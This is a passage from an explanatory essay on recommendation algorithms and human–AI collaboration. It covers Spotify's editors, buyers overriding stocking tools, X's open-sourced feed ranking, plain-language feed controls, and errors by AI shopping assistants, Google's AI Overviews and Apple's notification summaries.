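An editor first decides what the playlist is for, in this case singing along on a road trip to songs that people know by heart. She then searches Spotify's catalogue and collects candidates in a large pool. An algorithm picks songs from the pool for each listener and orders them based on what that person has played, skipped and saved. Fans of indie rock and hip-hop get different songs, but an editor has judged all of them singable.

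Spotify says that singability is hard to describe to an algorithm, since it might come from a catchy refrain or from a recent film or TV show that used the song and reminded people of their teenage years. Editors only have to recognise a singable song. They also don't have to settle on one list for everyone, so they can include less obvious songs that only some listeners will love.

A Stitch Fix stylist chooses for one client, whereas a Spotify editor builds one pool of songs for every listener. Spotify had 406 million active users when Stackpole wrote *How Wayfair and Spotify use machine learning to engage customers*. If a person spent five minutes a week choosing songs for each of them, the company would need about 850,000 full-time curators. But an editor choosing for everyone can't respond to a note from one listener. If she has just been through a divorce, the algorithm may play her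 wedding song in the car because the editor correctly judged it to be singable.

The pool limits how bad the algorithm's mistakes can be, as the editors' homepage did in the German news experiment. It also creates exposure bias, since nobody can skip or save a song the editor left out. Editors see how the songs in the pool perform, but they need other evidence about the songs they left out, such as what people play elsewhere on Spotify.

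Tony Jebara, then Spotify's head of machine learning, said the company relies on editors partly because they can tell it when a new genre is emerging. This is reasonable, since a new genre has few plays for an algorithm to learn from.

Spotify's evidence is weak, however. The company says over 81% of listeners name personalisation as what they like most about the service. But Discover Weekly is personalised too, and no editor picks its songs, so the figure doesn't show that editors improve anything. A better test would give some listeners songs from an editor's pool and others songs that an algorithm picked from the whole catalogue for the same purpose.

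### When buyers overruled the algorithm

Klingenberg thought Stitch Fix's service would be much worse without stylists. An American chain of car-parts shops tested a similar belief about its own staff. Its buyers decide which parts each shop stocks. The company had built a tool that predicted demand from local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history, and flagged slow-selling parts for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of the tool's proposals.

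Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the buyers' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. The chain followed the overrides in some shops and ignored them in others. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, and shops were assigned to the two groups at random.

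For new products, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The tool had little sales history to learn from for these parts, but the buyers had another source of information. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore learn early which parts wear out. The buyers talk to them all the time and could get this information, which the tool lacked, by phone or over a drink after work.

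The overall loss came from older products, which made up most of the range. In a later experiment by the same researchers, about 3% of the products were new. If new products also brought in 3% of the profit in the first experiment, the overrides must have cost about 6.7% on everything else:

0.03 × 23% − 0.97 × 6.7% ≈ −5.8%.

At those rates, letting buyers overrule the tool on every product would raise total profit only if new products earned more than about 22% of the profit. Letting them overrule it only on new products would raise total profit by about 0.7%, but the chain would gain far more by stopping the other overrides.

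A buyer's conversations with suppliers can also bias her judgment, since suppliers want her to keep stocking their parts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a study at a large retailer in which managers improved on a model's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did worse when they gave in to pressure from people with other interests. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* suggests contracts that reduce this pressure, such as consignment, in which the shop pays the supplier only for what it sells. The supplier then has less reason to push a product that won't sell.

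### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

The later experiment let merchants (the researchers' term for buyers) step in earlier, by changing the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to decide how much each shop should stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that profit was 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention.

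A simple example shows how hard it is to improve a forecast. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two parts, and actual sales are 80 and 100. The squared errors are 400 and 0, an average of 200. A merchant who has heard bad news about this type of part lowers both forecasts to 85. The squared errors are now 25 and 225, an average of 125, so the forecasts are better overall, even though she made a correct one worse. But if there is a third part with a correct forecast of 100, and she lowers that to 85 too, her changes make the forecasts worse overall, raising the average squared error from 133 to 158.

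In general, if e is the algorithm's error and h is the merchant's change, and neither is consistently too high or too low, then

variance of the new error = var(e) + var(h) + 2 cov(e, h).

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes also add variance, so the variance of the error falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh what they add. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report in a web appendix that the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and their knowledge removed 4,130, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,770.

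Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from new products, where the merchants cut the average squared error by about 60%. They changed about four in five forecasts for established products, and the average error stayed almost exactly the same. Profit still rose on established products with high margins, since a better forecast is worth more on an expensive part that sells well. The top 20% of products by gross profit accounted for 97% of the total gain. For some of the least profitable products, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit.

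The two experiments don't show that people should correct an algorithm's inputs rather than override its decisions, because nobody randomly assigned merchants to one method or the other. The first experiment was also about removing slow sellers, where algorithms have plenty of history and buyers may be reluctant to give up on a product. Correcting inputs does make sense in principle, and Colson's team at Netflix did something similar with the film covers. A merchant who expects sales to double can enter that figure and let the algorithm weigh it against the cost of storage, whereas a buyer who rejects a removal can only keep the part. In both experiments, people helped most with new products.

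### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

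People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result was at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as a stylist does.

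In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people named birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

A rough calculation shows why the people judging hotel reviews couldn't improve on the AI. If people and the AI made their errors independently, they would disagree about nearly half of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about seven out of ten disagreements. To beat the AI, people had to choose correctly more often than that. Their combined score of 69% means they chose correctly in about six out of ten, assuming they changed their minds only when they disagreed with the AI.

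According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Liu and colleagues (2021) found that people with an AI did no better than the AI alone in three difficult tasks, even on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) examples, where the AI is weaker. A person can improve on an AI's answer in an unusual case only if she can tell that the AI is likely to be wrong, or knows something it doesn't, like the car-parts buyers who had news from manufacturers.

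People may also need practice working with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the papers in the 2024 review and found that most experiments were a single session in which nobody told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a version with this feedback. With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.12), while without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17).

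Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and no experiment randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results (g = −0.31), perhaps because people could not find out when a convincing explanation was wrong. Stitch Fix's practice software gave stylists quick feedback of this kind, although it came from simulated clients.

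The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find newer experiments with generative AI and extract the results, so that the review can update itself. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

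The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Since the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, it mostly covers models weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The 2024 results suggest that as AI gets better at a task, a person with the final say will more often make things worse.

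Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, as at Spotify. The 2024 review had found too few such experiments for a firm conclusion, and the 2026 result is only a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

The earlier review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the later one found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) argues, based on a field experiment at a large fashion company, that algorithms people can understand may lead to worse decisions.

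None of this settles whether Stitch Fix should keep its stylists. In the hotel experiment, people and the AI judged the same reviews, but a stylist may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as a note saying that her client is going to the beach. Stitch Fix could measure how much its stylists help by sending a few randomly chosen clients, with their permission, a box that the algorithm had filled alone. If it also let a language model read the clients' notes for half of those boxes, it would learn how much of the stylists' advantage comes from reading the notes.

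## X, Facebook and YouTube: removing hand-written rules and adding user instructions

A Stitch Fix client can tell her stylist in a note that she is going to the beach, but social media feeds have mostly had to rely on people's clicks. In September and October 2026, YouTube and Facebook began to accept requests in users' own words. X, formerly Twitter, had taken a different course that January, when it published a ranking system built around one large neural network and announced that it had removed most of its engineers' hand-written rules.

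### One network in place of hundreds of features

X first published code for its main feed, For You, in March 2023. That system already used deep learning. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simple statistical model cut down the pool of posts and a neural network ranked the rest. But engineers had designed hundreds of the inputs by hand. These hand-engineered features included a reputation score from 0 to 100 for each account, calculated with a formula.

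It also had heuristics, or rules of thumb, that changed the ranking directly. One raised the scores of verified accounts, and the first change an outsider proposed to the published code was to weaken that rule, according to CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University.

According to its documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the new system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the site for others. For this search, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for each post. The system scores each pair of lists as matrix factorisation did at Netflix and keeps the highest-scoring posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts the user has already seen.

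A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then estimates how likely she is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on. X adapted this transformer from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The transformer's main input is the sequence of her past actions. The system ranks the posts by a weighted sum of the estimated probabilities, with some adjustments, and a final filter removes spam and violent material.

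JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, reports that the system starts with a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35 on the screen. It also reports that the network now predicts about sixty things, up from 15 in January, and that a predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

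The weights apply to the probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not to counts of past actions, so the people who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. A 5% chance that she will like a post adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to its score, and a one in 10,000 chance that she will report it subtracts 0.023. The weight for reports has to be large because reports are so rare.

### The rules that remain

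X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The claim about features seems fair for the transformer, which learns from what the user did instead of from scores that engineers designed, but it is not true of the whole system. In the August code, for instance, a post's score also depends on whether its author and the viewer follow each other, a factor that engineers chose and added to the formula themselves.

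The claim about heuristics is harder to check, because X has not published a count of its rules before and after. Many certainly remain:

| Rule in the 2026 code | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25% | One busy account filling the feed |
| Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score | Strangers crowding out the accounts she chose |
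| One post by a little-known author can move up to about 15th place | New authors never getting an audience, and so never producing data |
| The selection favours posts that differ from one another | A feed about a single subject |
| Only the highest-scoring branch of a conversation appears | The same argument several times over |
| Posts that contain a muted word, or come from a muted or blocked account, never appear | The network bringing back what the user has rejected |

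Some of these rules are older than the new system. Shaped's *X's Open Source Algorithm* describes a limit in the 2023 code on consecutive posts by one author. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined X's 2025 update of the older code and found the same 75% for accounts the user doesn't follow.

Even a better network would need some hand-written rules. X's transformer scores each post without information about the other posts being considered, so the system can reuse saved scores for three minutes if the user refreshes the page. But the network can't take into account that a post would be the fifth in a row by the same author, so X needs a separate rule for repeated authors.

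JOPR's figures for this rule fit the formula

share of the score kept = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ,

where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. Suppose one account has eight posts that score 0.50 each, and twenty other accounts have one post each that scores 0.30. Without the rule, the eight posts take the first eight places. With it, they score 0.50, 0.31, 0.22 and less, so two stay at the top and six fall below all twenty of the others.

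### What X left out

The January release lacked the values of the weights, the training data and the trained network. PPC Land reports that it also lacked the advertising code, which Musk had promised. In May, X added code for placing advertisements and a small, two-layer trained version of the network. In August, it published the weights and more of its filters. None of these releases seems to include the full-size network or the records of behaviour it learned from.

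These gaps matter more than they did in 2023 because more of the ranking now depends on the neural network. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hamburg media institute Leibniz-HBI, argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that biases once visible in the code may now be hidden inside the trained model. He thinks the model has learned to favour populist and right-wing posts because they provoke many reactions. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the code alone. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders can't verify that a company runs the code it publishes.

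In August X also gave users a page called "Under the Hood". According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that shows how the ranking system has affected their posts and account. This may help authors who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it is less useful to readers who wonder why their feeds make them angry.

### Ragebait and the weight on replies

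A study of 715 American users supports the complaint that For You promotes ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into responding. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed tended to match the values they stated in a questionnaire, while posts the algorithm favoured tended to conflict with them. The conflict was clearest in posts that people replied to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers think the algorithm learned a lot from them and so showed people more posts like the ones they argued with.

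Musk has criticised the algorithm too. In January he called it "dumb" and promised improvements, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

Neither the study nor Musk's remark shows that removing rules caused the problem. The study's data come from September and October 2024, more than a year before X published the new system. The study was also observational, so it can't separate the algorithm's effect from other differences between users. Musk's remark was already in the news on the day X released the code, and as reported, he did not blame the missing rules. X could test whether the old rules mattered by restoring them for some randomly chosen users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's, but it has not published such a test.

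A more likely cause is that the system was optimized for the wrong target. In the 2023 system, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, or 27 times that of a like, and an angry reply counted as much as a friendly one. X has since cut the weight to 5. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait. He said that in July X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold. He did not say how X had measured the reduction.

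In the published code, the change adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, so the weight becomes four times as large, not fifteen. An invented example shows how this can push ragebait down. A stranger's provocative post has a 2% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply. Counting only those two actions and the discount for strangers, it scores

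0.75 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.06) = 0.23.

Without the bonus, a friend's holiday photograph with a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.20 and ranks below the provocative post. With the bonus, it scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.65 and ranks well above it. X had announced six months earlier that most heuristics were gone, but it apparently used this new one to fix one of its worst problems.

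### Why remove rules at all

Hand-written rules go out of date. The repository that Bekavac and Mayer examined had about 615,000 lines and still included code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer used. They found 36 references in that code to parameters that an auditor could easily have mistaken for active ones. Critics called the 2023 code tangled, according to PPC Land. Unused code doesn't affect the feed, but an engineer might change a number in it without realizing that the change does nothing.

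Numbers that still matter can become outdated too. X's weights partly compensate for how common each action is. If a redesigned reply button doubled the number of replies, the network would learn to predict about twice as many, which would double their influence on the ranking without anyone changing their weight.

Rules can also combine in ways nobody intended. An account's third post keeps about 44% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%, so a stranger's third post keeps only about 33%. An engineer who tested each discount separately might never have looked at the two together. Ten rules that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a team to test on live users.

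A network that retrains on recent data can adjust to many such changes. This is a good reason to replace rules that only guess at what people will click on, which the network can learn from data, but not to drop rules that correct the target, such as the bonus for friends' posts. Even with more data on what people reply to, the network would not have learned that they regretted the argument.

### Requests in users' own words

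On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced controls that let people add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). A large language model interprets the request. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines the instructions with its existing signals. Those signals feed several machine-learning models that choose and rank the recommendations, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

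YouTube's Custom Feeds, announced on 23 September, let a user create a second feed by describing it, for example as "evening wind down with long documentaries". The normal feed does not change, and the user can switch between the two or edit the description later. Yildirim (2026), in *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*, notes that Spotify began rolling out a similar option the same day and describes users' notes as "gentle guidance".

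A separate feed suits someone who wants different things at different times. Her viewing history may contain both long documentaries and football highlights without showing which she wants tonight. But if she wants to stop seeing something, it may still appear in her normal feed.

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives an example of why people need to be able to say what they want. A reader's friend is having tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks the reader watches and reads everything she can find about it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but her feed keeps showing her content about the illness. The recommender is missing an input, because she heard the good news in a phone call or over dinner, which left no trace on the site.

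Suppose 1,000 people have spent two weeks this way. For 300 of them the worry continues, and they will open 20% of further posts about the illness. The other 700 have had good news and will open 5%. Their records look the same, so the best prediction for all of them is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%.

If people open 8% of other posts, a feed that ranks by clicks will keep showing posts about the illness to everyone. Once the 700 people ask it to stop, the feed can show them other posts, and they will open 8% of those instead of 5% of the posts about the illness, so the request helps even a company that cares only about clicks.

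Now suppose the relieved readers are still a little frightened and open 12% of the posts about the illness, though they would rather not see them. A feed that ranks by clicks should ignore their request, because 12% is more than 8%. To honour it, the company has to give requests more weight than clicks.

### When an instruction conflicts with later clicks

Facebook combines a user's instructions with other signals, but Meta has not said how much weight it gives an instruction. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader opened 30 of the last 100 posts about the illness, and the system treats her request to see fewer as equivalent to ignoring 20 more. Her estimated rate of opening such posts falls only from 30% to 25% (30/120), and these posts still rank above others. The request would have to count as 200 ignored posts to bring the estimate down to 10%, and even then a few clicks on frightening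 headlines would raise it again.

A muted word on X works differently, because the filter removes every post that contains it, whatever the network predicts, and later clicks can't bring those posts back. Trattner wants explicit requests on all platforms to be equally binding. If a reader pauses a topic for a month, one click on a related article shouldn't end the pause. A request to see less of something could stay adaptable, as long as the platform explains what the request means. He also thinks a pause shouldn't affect the accounts the reader follows or stop her from finding the topic through search.

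One objection is that people change their minds without telling the software. Someone might ban football on the night her team loses a final and be reading match reports again by spring. If the ban stays in place, the feed never shows her football, so her clicks can't reveal that she wants it back. Her searches could help, because they show what she went looking for, whereas a click on a recommended post may only show that the headline was alarming. After several searches for football, the app could ask whether she wants to lift the ban. If she banned a topic because of an illness or a death, that question could be painful, so a pause with an end date she chose seems better.

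Written instructions also make it easier to ask for something the system can't identify reliably. "Keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is a clear request, but the software still has to decide whether a report on a burst water main is a disaster video. Trattner proposes that the app show how it has interpreted a request and let the user correct it. Muting a word is cruder but more predictable. Someone who mutes "cancer" will still see posts about chemotherapy and may miss a friend's joke about star signs. But she can work out why.

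### Do feed controls work?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's older controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones in each group.

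Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its controls were not meant to block whole topics. That may be so, but many people who clicked "Not interested" probably expected a larger effect. "Don't recommend channel" worked best because it gives the clearest instruction. A system can identify a channel with certainty, but not a topic.

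Facebook's "See less" control for parenting advertisements also had little measurable effect in Castleman and Korolova's small experiment. According to Trattner, TikTok acknowledges that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

Some platforms let people switch the ranking algorithm off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X in 2023 with users of both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions on some political questions. Switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

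This experiment used X's old system, and Mozilla tested buttons, not written requests. No independent test of Facebook's or YouTube's new controls seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. To test conflicts between instructions and clicks, researchers could ask volunteers to exclude a topic for a month, then have a randomly chosen half of them search for one article about it and read it. If the topic comes back sooner for that half, the search and click weakened their explicit request.

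## Shopping assistants and AI summaries: failures of broadly trained models

In Facebook's written controls, a language model interprets the request, but other models still choose the posts. In a shopping assistant, a language model interprets the request and also writes the recommendation. Developers train such models on text from much of the public web, so few everyday requests should be unfamiliar to them. These assistants still make strange mistakes, but most of the best-known ones had causes other than narrow training data.

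### From a request to a recommendation

Suppose a shopper types "warm waterproof boots for my mother, under $100". In a typical shopping assistant, a language model turns the request into search terms and filters, and a search engine or a shop's catalogue returns candidates. The assistant cuts these to a shortlist, reads their descriptions and reviews, and writes a recommendation. Some assistants can also place the order.

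According to ProMarket, shoppers used to encounter these stages separately. They found reviews through a search engine, got endorsements from influencers and saw rankings on a marketplace, and could decide how much to trust each. An assistant combines them into one answer, which makes it harder to see where an error came from. Small error rates also compound across stages. If each of four stages is correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are correct only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

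A shopper's request may leave out information the assistant needs to make a good recommendation. Fortune (2025) reports that when Bloomberg asked several assistants what to buy mom for Christmas, the top suggestion was a cosy bathrobe. Walmart's assistant chose a pink hooded one with "Mama Bear" on it. A bathrobe is a reasonable gift for the average mother, and the request included no other details about this one. An assistant could ask a question or two first, as a good salesperson would.

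A shopping assistant may choose from too few products. In LSU's *Santa's AI Elf* (2025), one of the university's experts describes using an AI tool for choosing downhill skis that turned out to come from a single ski brand, so it could find the best ski for him only within that brand's range.

A model can also fail because the world has changed since it was trained. When the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, its website disappeared and the clothing company NEXT bought the business. Scammers set up sites with names that included words such as "official" and "London". Automated Home reports that ChatGPT has since removed the fraudulent sites from its search index. This is concept shift, because the right answer to "Where is Russell & Bromley's website?" had changed, although the names also fooled many people.

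An assistant's wording can mislead shoppers even when its candidates are good and its sources are honest. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive, and a shop that judged its assistant by sales would count this distortion as a success. The university's researchers tried 18 remedies on six models, and none consistently removed such biases, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*.

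### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews, short AI-written answers that appear with the search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One advised using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another was a serious reply to the question of how many rocks a person should eat.

Google explained the errors in its post *AI Overviews*. AI Overviews uses a customised language model, but it also searches the web and is supposed to show only information that the top results support. Google said the feature therefore seldom made things up, and that its errors usually came from misreading the query or the language of a page, or from finding little good material.

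Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. Google calls such a gap a "data void". A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website, and the overview repeated the joke and linked to that page. The glue advice came from a sarcastic post in a discussion forum. Search engines can't ignore forums, because they are often the best source of first-hand advice on problems such as fixing a dishwasher.

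A person would have recognised both jokes, because people know not to eat rocks or glue. The language model had probably learned this too, and might have answered correctly without search results. But Google had made the model base its answers on search results to stop it from inventing things, and those results included the jokes.

The problem also predates language models. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, recalls that in 2005 a search for "miserable failure" brought up President George W. Bush's official biography because pranksters had manipulated the ranking. People could see that the result was a page about Bush, whereas an AI overview can present a stranger's joke as Google's own answer.

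Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions and stopped showing overviews for them, limited the use of satire and humour, and restricted user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. It also showed overviews less often for the kinds of questions where they had not helped, and tightened the rules for health questions. Many of these changes withhold the overview when it is likely to be wrong. Search engine users lose little when this happens, because they still get the ordinary list of links.

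We can't tell from the screenshots how often overviews were wrong. Many were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Google also handles so many searches that even a very accurate system would regularly produce glaring errors. If overviews appeared on 500 million searches a day and 99.9% of them were right, half a million would still be wrong. Google said that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but this counts harmful or obscene material, not ordinary mistakes. On accuracy, it said only that overviews were about as good as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page at the top of the results.

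In June 2024, the feature recommended glue again. According to Android Authority, it drew this time on news articles about the first mistake. This was an unusual feedback loop, because a data void had caused the first mistake and coverage of that mistake then filled the void.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, one of the journalists who wrote about the glue, made the pizza and ate it. In *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year*, Notopoulos (2025) admits that the answers have improved a lot and that she now uses them all the time. This is only one person's impression, but she had good reason to welcome another mistake.

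### Apple's false headlines

Apple's notification summaries condensed the alerts that apps send to an iPhone. In December 2024, one summary falsely reported, under the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts with the BBC's logo. One named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before the match took place, and the other reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

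Here the sources were accurate. The BBC had published no such thing, and the model introduced the errors when it shortened the headlines. Willison (2024) mentions another case, where a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". A summary has room for only a few words, and "Netanyahu" and "arrested" are the most striking ones in the story, but without "warrant" they describe an arrest that had not happened.

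Willison understood that the summaries came from a model with about 3 billion parameters running on the phone. That is small for a language model, and a larger one would probably have made fewer such mistakes. The headlines weren't very unusual, so there is little reason to blame a distribution shift.

The BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this wasn't enough because a label would not correct a false headline. Apple then switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps, in what it called a temporary suspension. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that, for other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, warned that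 they might contain mistakes, and let people turn them off from the lock screen. Summaries for news apps returned with iOS 26 in autumn 2025 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning.

Willison concluded that a person should review any headline a language model writes. Such review would be difficult on a phone, where the model condenses the alerts each user has accumulated. But news alerts, unlike other notifications, hardly need condensing, because an editor has already written each one to fit on a lock screen. During the suspension, people saw the editor's version.

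### What an absurd answer can tell us

An answer that no sensible person would give is tempting evidence that a model has met something unlike its training data. These cases show why that doesn't follow:

| Error | Question or input | Source | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | A sensible cooking question | A joke in a forum | Poor source |
| Eating rocks | Almost nobody had asked it | Satire, and little else | Unfamiliar question with a poor source |
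| "Mangione shoots himself" | An ordinary news alert | Accurate | Invention by the model |

Only the question about rocks was clearly out-of-distribution, and even there its rarity led to the failure by way of the search. Few people had asked it, so there were few serious answers for the search to find.

When an answer is false, testers should first check its source. If the source contains the false statement, either the search returned a bad source or the model failed to recognise a joke. If the source is accurate, the model made the error. To blame unfamiliarity, we would also need to know that the model does worse on unfamiliar questions when the sources are equally good. Suppose testers give an assistant accurate sources for 1,000 common questions and 1,000 rare ones. If it gets 20 wrong in each group, rarity isn't causing errors, and the company should work on its sources. If it gets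 20 of the common questions and 80 of the rare ones wrong, unfamiliarity adds 6 percentage points to the error rate.

Questions about recent events test more directly how models handle what their training didn't cover. MediaPost reports that models in the San Diego study gave wrong or fabricated answers to 60% of questions about events after their training data ended. A person who had missed the news would usually say so. A web search can supply the missing facts, but it brings back the risk of poor sources. The Humanity's First Exam results show that even the best models of late 2026 occasionally fail on questions that people find easy, without any web sources to mislead them.

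### A mock shop for buying agents

When an assistant buys something itself, researchers can vary one feature of the shop and see what the assistant picks. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon, in eight categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each agent received a screenshot and instructions to choose a good product for a typical person, then put one in the cart.

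The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all well behind the best models of late 2026. All three almost always followed a simple instruction, such as to stay within a budget or buy a certain colour. They did less well in a test with no instruction, where the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 29% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. The older GPT-4o missed it 72% of the time, not far from the 87.5% expected from random choice among eight products. Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model, never missed it. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences in price or rating were larger.

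In a larger experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the chance that an agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)].

The score U adds up the contributions of the product's position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. A contribution of b multiplies the odds of choosing a product by eᵇ, if nothing else changes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label contributed 1.897, multiplying the odds by 6.7. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9. The label makes the odds 6.7 to 9, a chance of 43%. The same label would raise the product's chance from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20% for GPT-4.1. The "Sponsored" label would lower it to between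 8% and 9% for all three models.

We can also use the published estimates to calculate how often each agent would choose each position if all eight products were identical. If position had no effect, each position would be chosen 12.5% of the time, and the bottom row 50%.

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% |
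| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 more likely to choose it, by about as much as halving its price would. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only 17%.

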